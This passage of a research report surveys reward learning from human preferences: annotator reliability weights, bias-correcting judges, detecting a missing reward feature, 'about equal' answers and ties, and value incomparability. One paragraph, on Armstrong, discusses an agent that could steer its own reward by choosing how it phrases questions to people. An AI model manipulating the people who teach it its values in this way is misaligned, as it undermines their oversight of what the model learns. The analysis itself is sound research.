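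Barnett and colleagues' agent asks the person whose answer it expects to bring its estimate of the reward closest to the truth. In a simulation with 21 people, whose β ranged from 0 to 4, the agent learned what they valued in restaurants faster than one that always asked the most reliable person. It began with reliable people, to find out which features were good or bad, and moved to less reliable ones to find out how much each feature mattered. The method relies on knowing every person's β and on their errors following the Boltzmann curve. When the agent is choosing between clicks and smiles, which predict opposite answers, the most reliable person is still the best one to ask.

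In practice the agent isn't told how reliable each person is. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates reliabilities together with the rewards, using only the comparisons that paid workers made. Each worker s has a coefficient β_s between −1 and 1. At 1 the worker follows the Bradley-Terry model, at 0 they answer at random, and at −1 they pick the worse option as reliably as a worker at 1 picks the better one. The method can still learn from a worker at −1 by reversing their answers.

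The method starts every worker at 0.8 and alternates between two steps. One step finds the rewards that best fit the answers, giving more weight to workers whose β is far from zero. The other updates each worker's β:

β_s = Σ dᵢ / (2 Σ κᵢ dᵢ²)

The sums run over the worker's comparisons. For each comparison, dᵢ is the estimated reward of the chosen item minus that of the rejected item, and κᵢ is a positive weight that the method computes from its current estimates. The result is large if the worker mostly chooses the item with the higher estimated reward, near zero if they choose at random, and negative if they mostly choose the item with the lower one. After each round, the method rescales the rewards to a standard size and adjusts every β to match.

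This works without calibration because many people judge the same items. If one worker's answers imply gaps twice as large as another's, the first worker is twice as reliable, whatever the scale. The answers can't determine the scale itself or the sign. Reversing the sign of every β and every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged, so honest workers would give the same answers as saboteurs with the opposite reward. Fixing the sign requires assuming that most of the workers are honest.

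The gain on real data was small. In one dataset, about 4,000 workers made 250,000 judgements about which of two faces was older. Shejole and colleagues' method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly by actual age, compared with 79.01% for the plain Bradley-Terry model. The dataset already excluded workers who had failed easy questions, which may have left little room for improvement. On a smaller set of judgements about how hard a text is to read, the figures were 69.59% and 68.04%, and an older method that also estimates reliability did slightly better than both.

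The difference grew when the researchers added simulated spammers, who clicked at random, always chose the same side or gave reversed answers. When spammers made up as much as 44% of the workforce, the new method kept most of its accuracy while the plain model's fell sharply. But in simulations with few answers and no spammers, the plain model did better, because it didn't have to estimate a β for each person.

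A worker with a negative β on the face-age task is wrong, because each person pictured has a true age. With clicks and smiles, a negative β could equally describe someone who wants the opposite of what the others want.

### Questions that mislead most people

Some questions lead both careful and careless people to the same wrong answer. In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a former philosophy student who cares deeply about social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second answer, which can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

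The Boltzmann model with a positive β always predicts that most people will pick the better option, so it cannot describe questions where most people pick the worse one. An agent that trusts the model will conclude that the popular answer is better. Lowering β for everyone only makes the agent less sure of this wrong conclusion.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each answer its own β. A language model reads the question, the two responses and the person's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The formula for β is then

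β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ sets how biased an answer must look before the agent discounts it, and k sets how abruptly the discount begins. β is near 1 for an answer that looks unbiased and near 0 for one that looks biased. The discount depends on both the question and the person's answer, so a correct answer to the Linda problem keeps its full weight.

Using different values of β for different answers can overturn a majority. Suppose three people give the biased answer and one gives the correct one. One candidate reward scores the correct answer a point higher than the biased one, and the other scores it a point lower. With β = 1 for everyone, the log-odds favour the wrong candidate by 3 − 1 = 2. With β = 0.1 for everyone, they still favour it, by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. With β = 0.1 for each biased answer and β = 0.9 for the correct one, they favour the right candidate by 0.9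 − 0.3 = 0.6.

Horter and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to provoke cognitive biases. They simulated annotators who chose the biased answer three times out of four. Before training, a language model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly. Training it on these preferences with a fixed β lowered that to about 1.8%, while using a separate β for each answer raised it to 67.6%. Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did no better than fixing it at 1, as the calculation would suggest.

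Much of this improvement comes from the judge. The method raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points on the 21 kinds of bias where the judge's verdicts were more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point on the four kinds where its accuracy was below 55%. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias, which the researchers used to reverse its verdicts on the kinds it usually got wrong.

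A β that depends on the answer is also no longer a model of how people respond, because the probabilities it gives to the two possible answers need not add up to 1. It is better understood as a way to let the language model's judgment outweigh the person's answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people risks paternalism, and reply that they do so only for errors that psychologists have documented for decades. This is reasonable for the Linda problem, where one answer violates the laws of probability. But if most people prefer clicks to smiles, no such law shows that they are wrong, and a language model that calls their preference a bias may be replacing it with its own.

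### When the right reward is missing

All these methods assume that the true reward is among the agent's candidates. If it isn't, even perfectly consistent people will seem to contradict themselves. In a 2018 conference paper, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues used β to detect when the true reward is missing. They extended the method in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020).

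Their robot keeps a joint probability for every combination of a candidate θ and a value of β, and updates it with each new piece of human input:

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(input | θ, β) × b(θ, β)

The robot then finds the most probable β under each candidate. A candidate that explains the input well gets a high β. Every candidate has weights of length 1, since otherwise a candidate could get a higher β merely by using smaller numbers. If the β for every candidate is below a threshold, the robot concludes that something is wrong with its list. It can then stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input.

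Bobu and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that moves cups from a shelf to a table. Its candidate rewards are based on efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. After a computer-generated demonstration that kept the cup perfectly close to the table, the robot gave the right candidate a high probability, with the highest β. A person's slightly clumsy demonstration of the same thing led it to the same candidate with a somewhat lower β. The third demonstration was flawless, but it kept the cup away from the person's body, a feature that none of the candidates included. The robot's belief then spread almost evenly over all the candidates, at the lowest values of β.

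The happy-people agent can run into the same problem. Suppose its only candidates are "click" and "smile", but what people care about is whether the agent solved their problem. It asks ten people each of two questions:

| Question | Option A | Option B | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Click, no smile, problem solved | Smile, no click, problem unsolved | 9 "A", 1 "B" |
| 2 | Click, no smile, problem unsolved | Smile, no click, problem solved | 1 "A", 9 "B" |

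If "click" is right, "A" is the better option in both questions, so only 10 of the 20 answers are correct and the best-fitting β is 0. If "smile" is right, "B" is better in both, and the result is the same. An agent with a fixed β would see ten answers on each side, return to even odds and perhaps go on asking. An agent that fits β under each candidate learns that neither predicts the answers better than chance. If it added "solved" to the candidates, 18 of the 20 answers would be correct under it, and the best β would be about 2.2.

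The agent also needs to ask varied questions. If it had asked only the first one, "click" would have explained nine answers out of ten and the agent would not have noticed anything wrong. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of their method. When a person wants something that isn't on the robot's list of candidate rewards, the list may still explain their current input fairly well, and the robot then mistakes the missing reward for slight noise. A longer and more flexible list makes this more likely, because more candidates can fit any one answer by chance.

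The agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat careless answers as a sign that the right reward is missing from its candidates. If twenty people press buttons at random, they will also give about ten answers on each side, and the best β will again be close to 0 under both candidates. A low β alone doesn't show which problem the agent has.

The distribution of the errors can distinguish carelessness from a missing feature. Careless people should split roughly evenly on both questions, but the people in the table agree strongly on each. If everyone pressed buttons at random, splits of 9 to 1 or more on both questions would occur only about once in 2,200 attempts. Under the "click" candidate, nine of the ten errors fall on question 2, which suggests that something about this question matters to people and is missing from the list. To notice this, the agent has to ask several people the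 same question or group similar questions, and grouping them correctly may require the feature it lacks.

Strong agreement on each question rules out plain carelessness, but it doesn't prove that a feature is missing. A confusing layout on question 2 that made most people press the wrong button would produce the same table. In that case, the agent should discount those answers and settle on "click", as Horter and colleagues' method might. But if people care about solved problems, discounting the answers would discard the best evidence of what they want, so it makes sense to ask about the suspicious questions before deciding whether to discount the answers.

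### Asking about a neglected feature

A robot can use the same approach when its errors point to one feature, as Merker and colleagues' coffee-carrying robot does. They had 12 people give new demonstrations to a real robot arm. The demonstrations slightly improved the learned reward when the robot had named the feature it was unsure about, but made it slightly worse when people had no guidance or had only watched the robot's attempt. People did not seem to work out for themselves what the robot had failed to learn.

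The same researchers have since replaced the extra demonstrations with two-option queries. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give each feature its own β, so that the scaled gap between A and B becomes

Σ βₗ wₗ (φₗ(A) − φₗ(B))

Here φₗ measures feature l, such as the distance to a person, and wₗ is how much that feature matters. A βₗ of zero means the feature didn't influence the answer because the person answering wasn't attending to it.

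The robot first sorts its features into three groups. It keeps what it learned about features that people demonstrated consistently, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then chooses the questions it expects to learn most from. These tend to be about the neglected features, because most of its uncertainty now concerns them. It can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it.

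In simulation, sorting the features this way improved the robot's performance by an average of 13% after five questions, compared with a standard method for choosing questions. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a kitchen scene where the simulated teacher had neglected two features. In a study with 12 people, sorting the features and naming the neglected one each led to a significantly better reward after ten questions, and using both helped more than expected from their separate effects. People also found the questions easier when the robot told them what to focus on.

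If the robot asks people to consider only the distance to a person, it can't learn from their answers how to trade that distance against spilled coffee. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few such narrow questions and then declined. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. The robot should probably return to broader questions once it has learned the basics about the neglected feature.

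These results suggest that errors can be concentrated in one part of a reward, and that questions about that part can repair it. They don't show that an agent can discover a feature it has never represented. In the study with people, the researchers told the robot which feature its earlier lessons had neglected, and that feature was already in its list of features. A robot with no way to measure its distance from a person could not have asked about that distance.

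## "About equal" and "cannot say" as signs of a small difference

In reward learning, people usually have to pick the better of two options. Someone who can barely tell them apart has to guess, and the agent treats the guess like any other answer. A developer can instead let people abstain by answering "about equal" or "cannot say". If people abstain because the difference in reward is too small for them to notice, an abstention is evidence that the difference is small, even though it doesn't rank the options.

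People abstain more often when options are close. In a robotics experiment in *DAPPER* (2025), people judged the two options indistinguishable in about 60% of queries when the options were very similar. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots, two chatbots tied less often when users preferred one more clearly (a correlation of −0.575). People also abstain for other reasons. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that they do so on very easy questions, and they also abstain when neither option is better but the two are not equally good. A small difference is the easiest of these explanations to turn into a likelihood.

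### The indifference threshold

In 1967, the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added a threshold to the Bradley-Terry model. They reasoned that some judges can't perceive small differences and so have no preference to express. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues build on a 1977 paper by K. Krishnan and use the same formula to teach robots what people want.

The person perceives the scaled gap plus a random error, as in the Bradley-Terry model. They answer "A" if the perceived gap is above the indifference threshold δ, "B" if it is below −δ, and "about equal" if it is in between. Writing g for the true scaled gap,

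P("A") = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − g))

P("B") = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + g))

P("about equal") = 1 − P("A") − P("B")

With δ = 0, nobody abstains and the formulas reduce to the Bradley-Terry model. With δ = 1, they give these probabilities:

| Scaled gap in favour of A | "A" | "B" | "About equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

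The threshold applies to the gap that people perceive, which includes random error, so they don't switch sharply from abstaining to stating a preference at any true gap. They state a preference 54% of the time when the true gap is zero, and they abstain 22% of the time when it is twice the threshold.

An agent can estimate δ by asking about options that look different but are equally good according to a made-up reward. The share of abstentions should then be (exp(δ) − 1) / (exp(δ) + 1), which is 24% for a δ of 0.5, 46% for 1 and 76% for 2.

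One value of δ may not suit every person or question. *SoliReward* (2025) points out that it is hard to give annotators a standard threshold for calling two generated videos equal. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) found that a single tie parameter could not fit the ties between all pairs of chatbots, and let the parameter depend on the pair. A large difference can also look small. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) notes that choices can stay near 50–50 if the important difference is hard to see, such as a subtle error deep in a long answer.

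What a tie tells the agent also depends on the button's wording. Chatbot Arena has a separate button for "tie (both bad)", and *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) models it as a distinct answer that becomes more likely when both chatbots are weak. That answer is evidence about how good the options are as well as about the gap between them.

### What an abstention does to the odds

The happy-people agent asks whether a click without a smile (A) is better than a smile without a click (B). With β = 2, the "click" candidate predicts a scaled gap of 2 and the "smile" candidate a scaled gap of −2. If δ = 1, both candidates give "about equal" a probability of 0.22, so an abstention doesn't change the odds between them.

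Suppose the agent has a third candidate, "either", which gives a reward of 1 if the person clicks, smiles or does both. It fits the training data as well as the other two, because clicks and smiles always occurred together in that data. Under "either", A and B are equally good, and "about equal" has a probability of 0.46. An abstention therefore favors "either" over each of the others by about 2 to 1. If all three candidates start out equally likely and five people abstain independently, the probability of "either" rises from 33% to 95%, whereas it would stay at 33% if the agent discarded abstentions.

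An abstention is stronger evidence for "either" when the other candidates predict that the question is easy. If "click" and "smile" predicted scaled gaps of 4 and −4, one abstention would favor "either" by about 11 to 1.

Definite answers also become stronger evidence when people can abstain. An "A" is 7.4 times as likely under "click" as under "smile" if people have to choose, and 15 times as likely if they can abstain, because many of those who would have narrowly picked the wrong option now answer "about equal". The agent therefore has to know which answers people were offered.

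### Choosing questions that people can answer

An agent that expects people to struggle with close options can avoid asking about them. Bıyık and colleagues show that volume removal, a popular method for choosing questions, does not avoid them. The method gives every candidate reward a weight. After each answer, the agent multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability of that answer under that candidate, without rescaling the weights to add up to 1. It picks the question that it expects to reduce the total weight the most.

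If the two options are identical, every candidate gives each answer a probability of one half, so either answer halves every weight. The agent learns nothing, because the odds between the candidates stay the same. Yet Bıyık and colleagues prove that no two-option question can remove more weight on average. The question about clicks and smiles also removes half the total weight, so it scores no higher under volume removal than a question with identical options.

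In practice, the search for the best question usually finds one whose options differ, but perhaps only slightly. Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot learning how fast it should move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. It splits the range in half by asking someone to compare 4.9 with 5.1, a question hardly anyone could answer reliably.

Their alternative is to maximise information gain, the amount by which the agent expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the reward. It can be written as

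information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | candidate)

H is entropy in bits, and the average over the candidates is weighted by their probabilities. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the person's reward, which comes from the person's own difficulty in answering. The best questions are therefore ones that the person can answer easily but whose answers the agent can't predict.

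With identical options and a forced choice, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. For the question about clicks and smiles, the agent's uncertainty is 1 bit and the person's is 0.53, so the gain is 0.47 bits. Letting people abstain changes the gain, depending on how readily they do so:

| Threshold δ | Share of people who abstain | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (forced choice) | 0% | 0.47 |
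| 1 | 22% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 48% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 72% | 0.23 |

An "about equal" button helps here if people use it sparingly, but hurts if they use it for every slight doubt. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly found that performance on robot tasks fell as the researchers widened the range of reward differences counted as "equally preferred". The table assumes that "click" and "smile" are the only candidates. Abstentions are more valuable if "either" is also a candidate.

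### When to stop asking

Questions take up people's time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain. The agent asks the question with the highest result and stops when even that result is negative. They prove that this rule is optimal for the total information gained minus the total penalty. Answers overlap in what they reveal, so the expected gain from a series of questions is at most the sum of their separate gains. If every question's penalty exceeds its gain, asking a series of them isn't worthwhile either.

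Suppose the agent has only the question about clicks and smiles, puts it to a different person each time, and stops when the expected gain from asking again is below 0.15 bits. With δ = 1, the expected gain from the first asking is 0.52 bits. If the answer is "A", the agent becomes 94% sure of "click", the expected gain from asking again drops to 0.14 bits, and it stops. If the answer is "about equal", the two candidates are still even and the expected gain is still 0.52 bits, so an agent with only these two candidates would keep asking for as long as people abstained. If "either" is also a candidate, the agent stops after three abstentions in a row, 82% sure of "either".

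A weakness of the rule is that it gives every bit of information equal weight, so the agent may seek information that would not change what it does. For example, it may try to find out which of two candidates is right when the same policy is best for both. Armstrong's measure of splintering could help, since it is zero in exactly that case.

### Tests on simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues tested their method on four simulated tasks: a simple mathematical system, a car driving near another car, a robot that tosses an object into a basket, and a robot arm that reaches past obstacles. They generated 100 random rewards and simulated people who answered according to each one, with δ = 1 when "about equal" was an allowed answer. Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal on all four tasks, with or without the "about equal" answer.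 Allowing that answer also helped volume removal, because a question with identical options was no longer its best question.

Allowing abstentions consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. To test whether the abstentions themselves were useful, the researchers compared a robot that learned from them with one that discarded them. Learning from them helped on three tasks and made very little difference on the mathematical system. In another simulation, each person had a different δ between 0 and 2, and the robot had to learn it along with the reward. It learned more slowly than a robot that knew δ, but faster than one that forced people to choose. The stopping rule came close to the best achievable total of information minus cost on every task.

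These simulated people all abstained exactly as the threshold model predicts. The simulations therefore show how useful abstentions are if the model is right, but they are not evidence for the model.

The researchers also ran studies with real people, 15 for the driving and tossing tasks and 12 for a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each method, in random order, and rated how easy each one was. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier on all three tasks. They also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, significantly so for driving and tossing. At the end of those two tasks, participants compared two behaviours, one based on the reward learned from each method, and significantly preferred the one from information gain.

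These studies support choosing questions that people can answer. They are weaker evidence about abstentions, because participants had to pick an option every time. Participants could say afterwards that they hadn't been able to tell the options apart, but the robot learned only from their choice.

### What forced choices do to learned rewards

Forcing people to choose may also make the agent underestimate the gaps. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that people follow the threshold model and pick either answer with equal probability when they would rather abstain. A reward model trained with the plain Bradley-Terry formula then gets more wrong answers than the formula predicts for the true gap, so it learns a smaller one. With δ = 1 and a true scaled gap of 2, people choose "A" 73% of the time because they prefer it and another 11% at random. Under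 the Bradley-Terry formula, the total of 84% corresponds to a gap of 1.67.

| True scaled gap | Learned gap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 2 | 1.67 | 16% |
| 4 | 3.58 | 10% |

Small gaps shrink by a larger percentage than big ones, so the agent learns the wrong trade-offs. If every gap shrank by the same percentage, only the scale would change. In the table, the largest gap is four times the smallest, but the agent would learn that it is about 4.5 times as large.

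The size of this distortion depends on how people answer when they have to choose. If they follow a faint impression that one option is better, rather than choosing at random, their answers fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly and there is no shrinkage. People probably do some of both. In the text-summarising project, dropping low-confidence answers generally didn't help, which suggests that hesitant choices are not purely random.

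Liu, Ge and Zhu tested three corrections for the distortion on a public dataset of forced choices. The best one raised a small language model's accuracy at predicting people's choices from 53% to 60%. They then applied it to a larger model, whose responses were compared with those of an uncorrected model by two other language models. The corrected model won 56% and 54% of the cases with a clear winner. In a separate experiment on learning from ties, they used two language models to label the ties because they had no suitable human data. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, one model labelled 847 as equally good and the other labelled 3,553, so their thresholds for a tie were very different.

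Many developers avoid forced guesses by discarding close pairs. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) cite Meta's Llama 3 as an example and test the effect of discarding these pairs. For each sentence in a translation task, they generated 32 translations and scored them automatically. They used the best and worst as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair.

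Chen and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train a model on clear pairs alone. It translated well, but when two translations were tied, it usually gave one of them a nearly 100% probability of being better. It recognised 87% of new clear pairs but only 33% of new tied ones. Adding the tied pairs to the training data with one translation marked as the winner made the translations worse. When the researchers instead labelled these pairs as ties and used Rao and Kupper's formula, the translations were as good as with clear pairs alone. The model then recognised 75% of clear pairs and 72% of tied ones, and the gaps it learned for tied pairs stayed close to zero. The researchers defined ties by automatic scores, so their results show what a model can learn from labelled ties but not whether people would abstain on the same pairs.

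More recent results mostly support this reading. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports that the plain Bradley-Terry model often assigns quite different rewards to two videos labelled as tied, while a model with a threshold keeps the difference near zero. The reward model in *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reasons in text before choosing "A", "B" or "tie", and its training data included 6,000 examples labelled as ties. It recognised 98.8% of ties, compared with 51.2% for a more conventional reward model, though the reasoning may account for some of the improvement.

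*RENEW* (2026) is an exception. On three puzzle tasks, it found little consistent difference between excluding ties and counting them as half a vote for each side. But half votes make less use of a tie than the threshold model does. In the example with clicks and smiles, they would count about 1.5 to 1 for "either" instead of 2 to 1. Also, a program generated all the answers, so nobody had to guess.

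*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends offering human annotators an "unsure" or "cannot judge" button and recording how often they use it. If they use it often, the question may be ambiguous or the instructions unclear, which would be a reason to rewrite the question before drawing conclusions about the reward gap.

### Learning from abstentions alone

Under some conditions, an agent can learn what people want from their abstentions alone. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016) prove this in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* for an agent looking for a boundary between two kinds of cases.

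The happy-people agent might look for such a boundary to find the exchange rate between clicks and smiles, if people value both. It asks people to choose between ten clicks without smiles and some number of smiles without clicks. Below a certain number of smiles people prefer the clicks, above it they prefer the smiles, and close to it they often abstain. Suppose the agent starts with a range of 0 to 40 smiles that contains the boundary. It asks repeatedly about 10, 20 and 30. If people abstain significantly more often at 20 than at 10, the boundary must be closer to 20 than to 10, so the agent can rule out everything below 10. It then divides the remaining range in the same way, and repeats this until the range is small enough. The full method also uses definite answers when they narrow the range sooner, and it works without advance knowledge of how often people abstain or make mistakes.

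Learning from abstentions can greatly reduce the number of questions an agent needs to ask. Suppose the chance of a definite answer and the amount by which definite answers beat a coin toss are both proportional to the distance from the boundary. To find the boundary to within an error of ε, an agent that relies on definite answers needs roughly 1/ε³ questions, while one that also uses abstentions needs roughly 1/ε. For a precision of 1% of the range, that means a million questions versus a hundred, leaving aside constants and logarithms. Yan and colleagues also compare someone who abstains when unsure with someone who guesses at random equally often. The number of questions grows as 1/ε for the first and 1/ε² for the second, because a guess, unlike an abstention, can mislead the agent.

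The result requires that people never abstain less as the question gets closer to the boundary, and that the same distance has the same effect on both sides. The abstention rate must also keep rising all the way to the boundary, so that whenever the distance shrinks by a third, the chance of a definite answer falls by at least some fixed percentage. If people abstain 68% of the time everywhere within a wide band around the boundary, their abstentions can't show where in the band the boundary is.

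The threshold model fails this last condition, which implies that people almost always abstain very close to the boundary. With δ = 1, they abstain only 46% of the time even when there is no gap. At a scaled gap of 0.5 they still abstain 44% of the time, and an agent would need thousands of answers to distinguish the two rates. Definite answers are much more useful there, since 38% of people answer "A" and 18% answer "B", and the agent could detect that imbalance with about a hundred questions. If people follow the threshold model, abstentions can help the agent find roughly where the boundary is, but it needs definite answers to locate it precisely.

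The person also has to answer afresh each time a question is repeated. *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2019) studies people who always abstain on the same questions, for instance because they know nothing about the subject. In the paper's model, whether someone abstains does not depend on the right answer, so an abstention changes only the agent's estimate of which questions the person will answer. The agent uses that estimate to choose better questions for that person.

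## Lasting disagreement as a sign that nothing settles the question

Suppose the happy-people agent has allowed for slips, estimated how reliable each person is, looked for missing features and let people answer "about equal", but people still disagree over whether a click without a smile is better than a smile without a click. Explanations based on random error, learnable biases or small differences all assume that some candidate reward is right and the agent only has to find it. The alternative is indeterminacy, which means that no fact makes one candidate reward right in a given case, so more answers won't help.

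Armstrong considers that nothing may settle the question, but only as a last resort. When the usual signs of happiness no longer occur together, people can first ask why they cared about happiness. If they valued an inner feeling, they can judge happiness by that feeling rather than by smiles. They can also turn to their preferences about how to extend their values, such as a liking for consistency, simplicity or respect for the individual. But these preferences may be ambiguous too, and people may extend the same value differently depending on how someone presents the problem. Armstrong suggests that we might then accept several extensions as possible, have the agent pursue a cautious mix of them, and conclude that there is nothing more to learn. He doubts, for example, that "liberty" has one right extension. People who agree that a prisoner lacks liberty may disagree about whether someone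 too poor to travel also lacks it.

### What could make one extension right

People can care a great deal about a question that has no answer. Armstrong, in *"Generalised" models*, gives the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences were strong but underdefined. Croatia was then part of communist Yugoslavia, so this person could usually support Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia at once. In the early 1990s Yugoslavia broke up, Croatia became independent, and supporting one cause could mean abandoning another. If someone had asked this person in 1985 which loyalty came first, there might have been no true answer.

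The case for indeterminacy is that perhaps nothing makes one extension right. The designer's intentions can't decide between the extensions if the designer never thought about people who smile without clicking. The designer's reasons may cover the new case, or they may support both extensions. What people would say after careful thought might decide it, but that could depend on the questions that prompted the thinking.

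Armstrong describes an agent that can predict that one question would lead people to give answers implying one reward, while another would lead them to give answers implying a very different one. By choosing the question, the agent comes close to choosing its own reward. Armstrong would have it learn from examples which questions people consider manipulative and avoid those. But a capable enough agent may eventually find several questions that count as fair and still lead to opposite rewards. People then have nothing left to teach it, because it knows that it could have learned the opposite from them just as fairly.

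If people's answers change with the wording of a question, that by itself is weak evidence that nothing settles the question, since wording also changes how people answer questions of fact. The evidence is stronger if people see both wordings, understand why they answered differently, and still can't say which answer they stand by.

The answer can matter a great deal even when nothing settles the question. Armstrong asks whether people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, can be truly happy. Either answer might do as a description. But if an agent's job is to increase happiness and it decides that these people's happiness doesn't count, it is free to sacrifice it to other goals.

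### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers have studied the same problem by asking how two options compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes legal philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. Raz called such options incommensurable. This report uses the term incomparability to mean that neither of two options is better and they are not equally good.

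The philosopher Ruth Chang named this reasoning the small-improvement argument, though versions of it go back to the 1950s. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, illustrates it with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet, where all that matters is which tastes better to you now:

1. The pie is neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. The pie with whipped cream is better than the pie without it.
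3. The pie with whipped cream is not better than the sorbet.
4. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally good, anything better than the pie would also be better than the sorbet. The pie with cream would then be better than the sorbet, which contradicts step 3. So the pie and the sorbet are not equally good.
5. The pie is therefore not better than the sorbet, worse than it or equally good.

Every step has to use the same standard. If the improvement were a free holiday with the pie, step 2 would be about overall value instead of taste. The improvement also has to be big enough to notice. If one spoonful of cream is too little, Chang adds a second spoonful and some cinnamon.

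The argument is valid, but people can only report how the desserts seem to them. Suppose the sorbet is in fact worth 8 and the pie 5, and cream adds 1. Someone who can't detect this ranking may say that neither dessert seems better. They notice that cream improves the pie, but the improved pie, worth 6, still doesn't seem better than the sorbet. They have made the judgements in steps 1 to 3, even though the sorbet is better. These judgements show that the person isn't treating the desserts as exactly equal, since someone who did should prefer the improved pie, but they don't rule out that the person doesn't know which is better.

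Chang replies that people are the authority on some comparisons, such as how good something tastes to them now, give or take a small margin of error. She says the same about pain. Someone might find a week of severe pain neither better nor worse than a year of moderate headaches, and not equally bad. For other comparisons, she argues that people need only be confident enough to act. You can reasonably go to work without proof that you turned off the kitchen lights, and in the same way you can be practically certain that neither of two options is better.

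The reply about taste is the stronger one. Being certain enough to act doesn't show that there is no hidden fact. People also have less authority over the meaning of "make people happy" than over the taste of pie. They may be the authority on whether they prefer clicks to smiles, but what the phrase should cover may also depend on the designer's reasons and on other people.

### A set of rewards instead of one

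A single reward function can't represent incomparability, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. A set of reward functions can. Let 𝓡 be the set of candidates that nothing rules out. Then

A is better than B if r(A) > r(B) for every r in 𝓡

If some members rank A above B and others rank B above A, the two options are unranked.

This idea has a long history in economics. Drago, Mussi and colleagues recount in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) that standard utility theory assumes completeness, which means that a rational person can rank any two options or find them equally good. The theory's founders, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, had doubts about this assumption. In 1962 Robert Aumann studied what remains of the theory without it, and argued that it isn't rational to force a decision on someone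 who can't choose. Efe Ok showed in 2002 that several utility functions together can represent incomplete preferences, where one option is clearly preferred only if all the functions agree. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok showed in 2004 that this approach can keep the other axioms of utility theory. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz similarly notes that lists of numbers might represent incomparable values even where single numbers can't.

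The small-improvement test distinguishes a set of two rewards from a 50/50 belief about which of them is right. Let A be a click without a smile, B a smile without a click, and A+ the same as A plus a small benefit worth 0.1 under both rewards.

| Comparison | Under "click" | Under "smile" | 50/50 belief | Set of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5: equally good | Unranked |
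| A+ and A | 1.1 and 1 | 0.1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.5: A+ is better | A+ is better |
| A+ and B | 1.1 and 0 | 0.1 and 1 | 0.6 and 0.5: A+ is better | Unranked |

An agent with a 50/50 belief averages the rewards, so A and B are exactly equal and any improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. If the agent instead keeps the set of rewards, an improved version of A (A+) is better than A but not better than B, as in Chang's dessert example.

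The belief and the set also differ in what an agent can learn from an answer. An agent with a 50/50 belief assumes that one candidate is right, so an answer can shift its odds and may be worth asking for. If both candidates belong in the set because nothing settles the question, there is no hidden fact for an answer to reveal.

Unlike unanimity, averaging also requires a way to compare the units of "click" with those of "smile". Multiplying every "smile" reward by ten raises the average for B to 5 and leaves the average for A at 0.5, so an agent that averages with a 50/50 belief now prefers B. An agent that requires unanimity still leaves A and B unranked, because multiplying one candidate's rewards by a positive number doesn't change the ranking under that candidate.

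Unanimity can still rank some options that seem impossible to compare. The philosopher Caspar Hare describes a choice between two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives A+ on heads and B+ on tails, where B+ is B with the same extra benefit of 0.1. The second gives B on heads and A on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the two results are unranked. But the first gamble has an expected reward of 0.6 under both candidates and the second has 0.5, so the first is unanimously ranked higher. Hare also concludes that people should choose the first gamble.

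### Parity and vagueness

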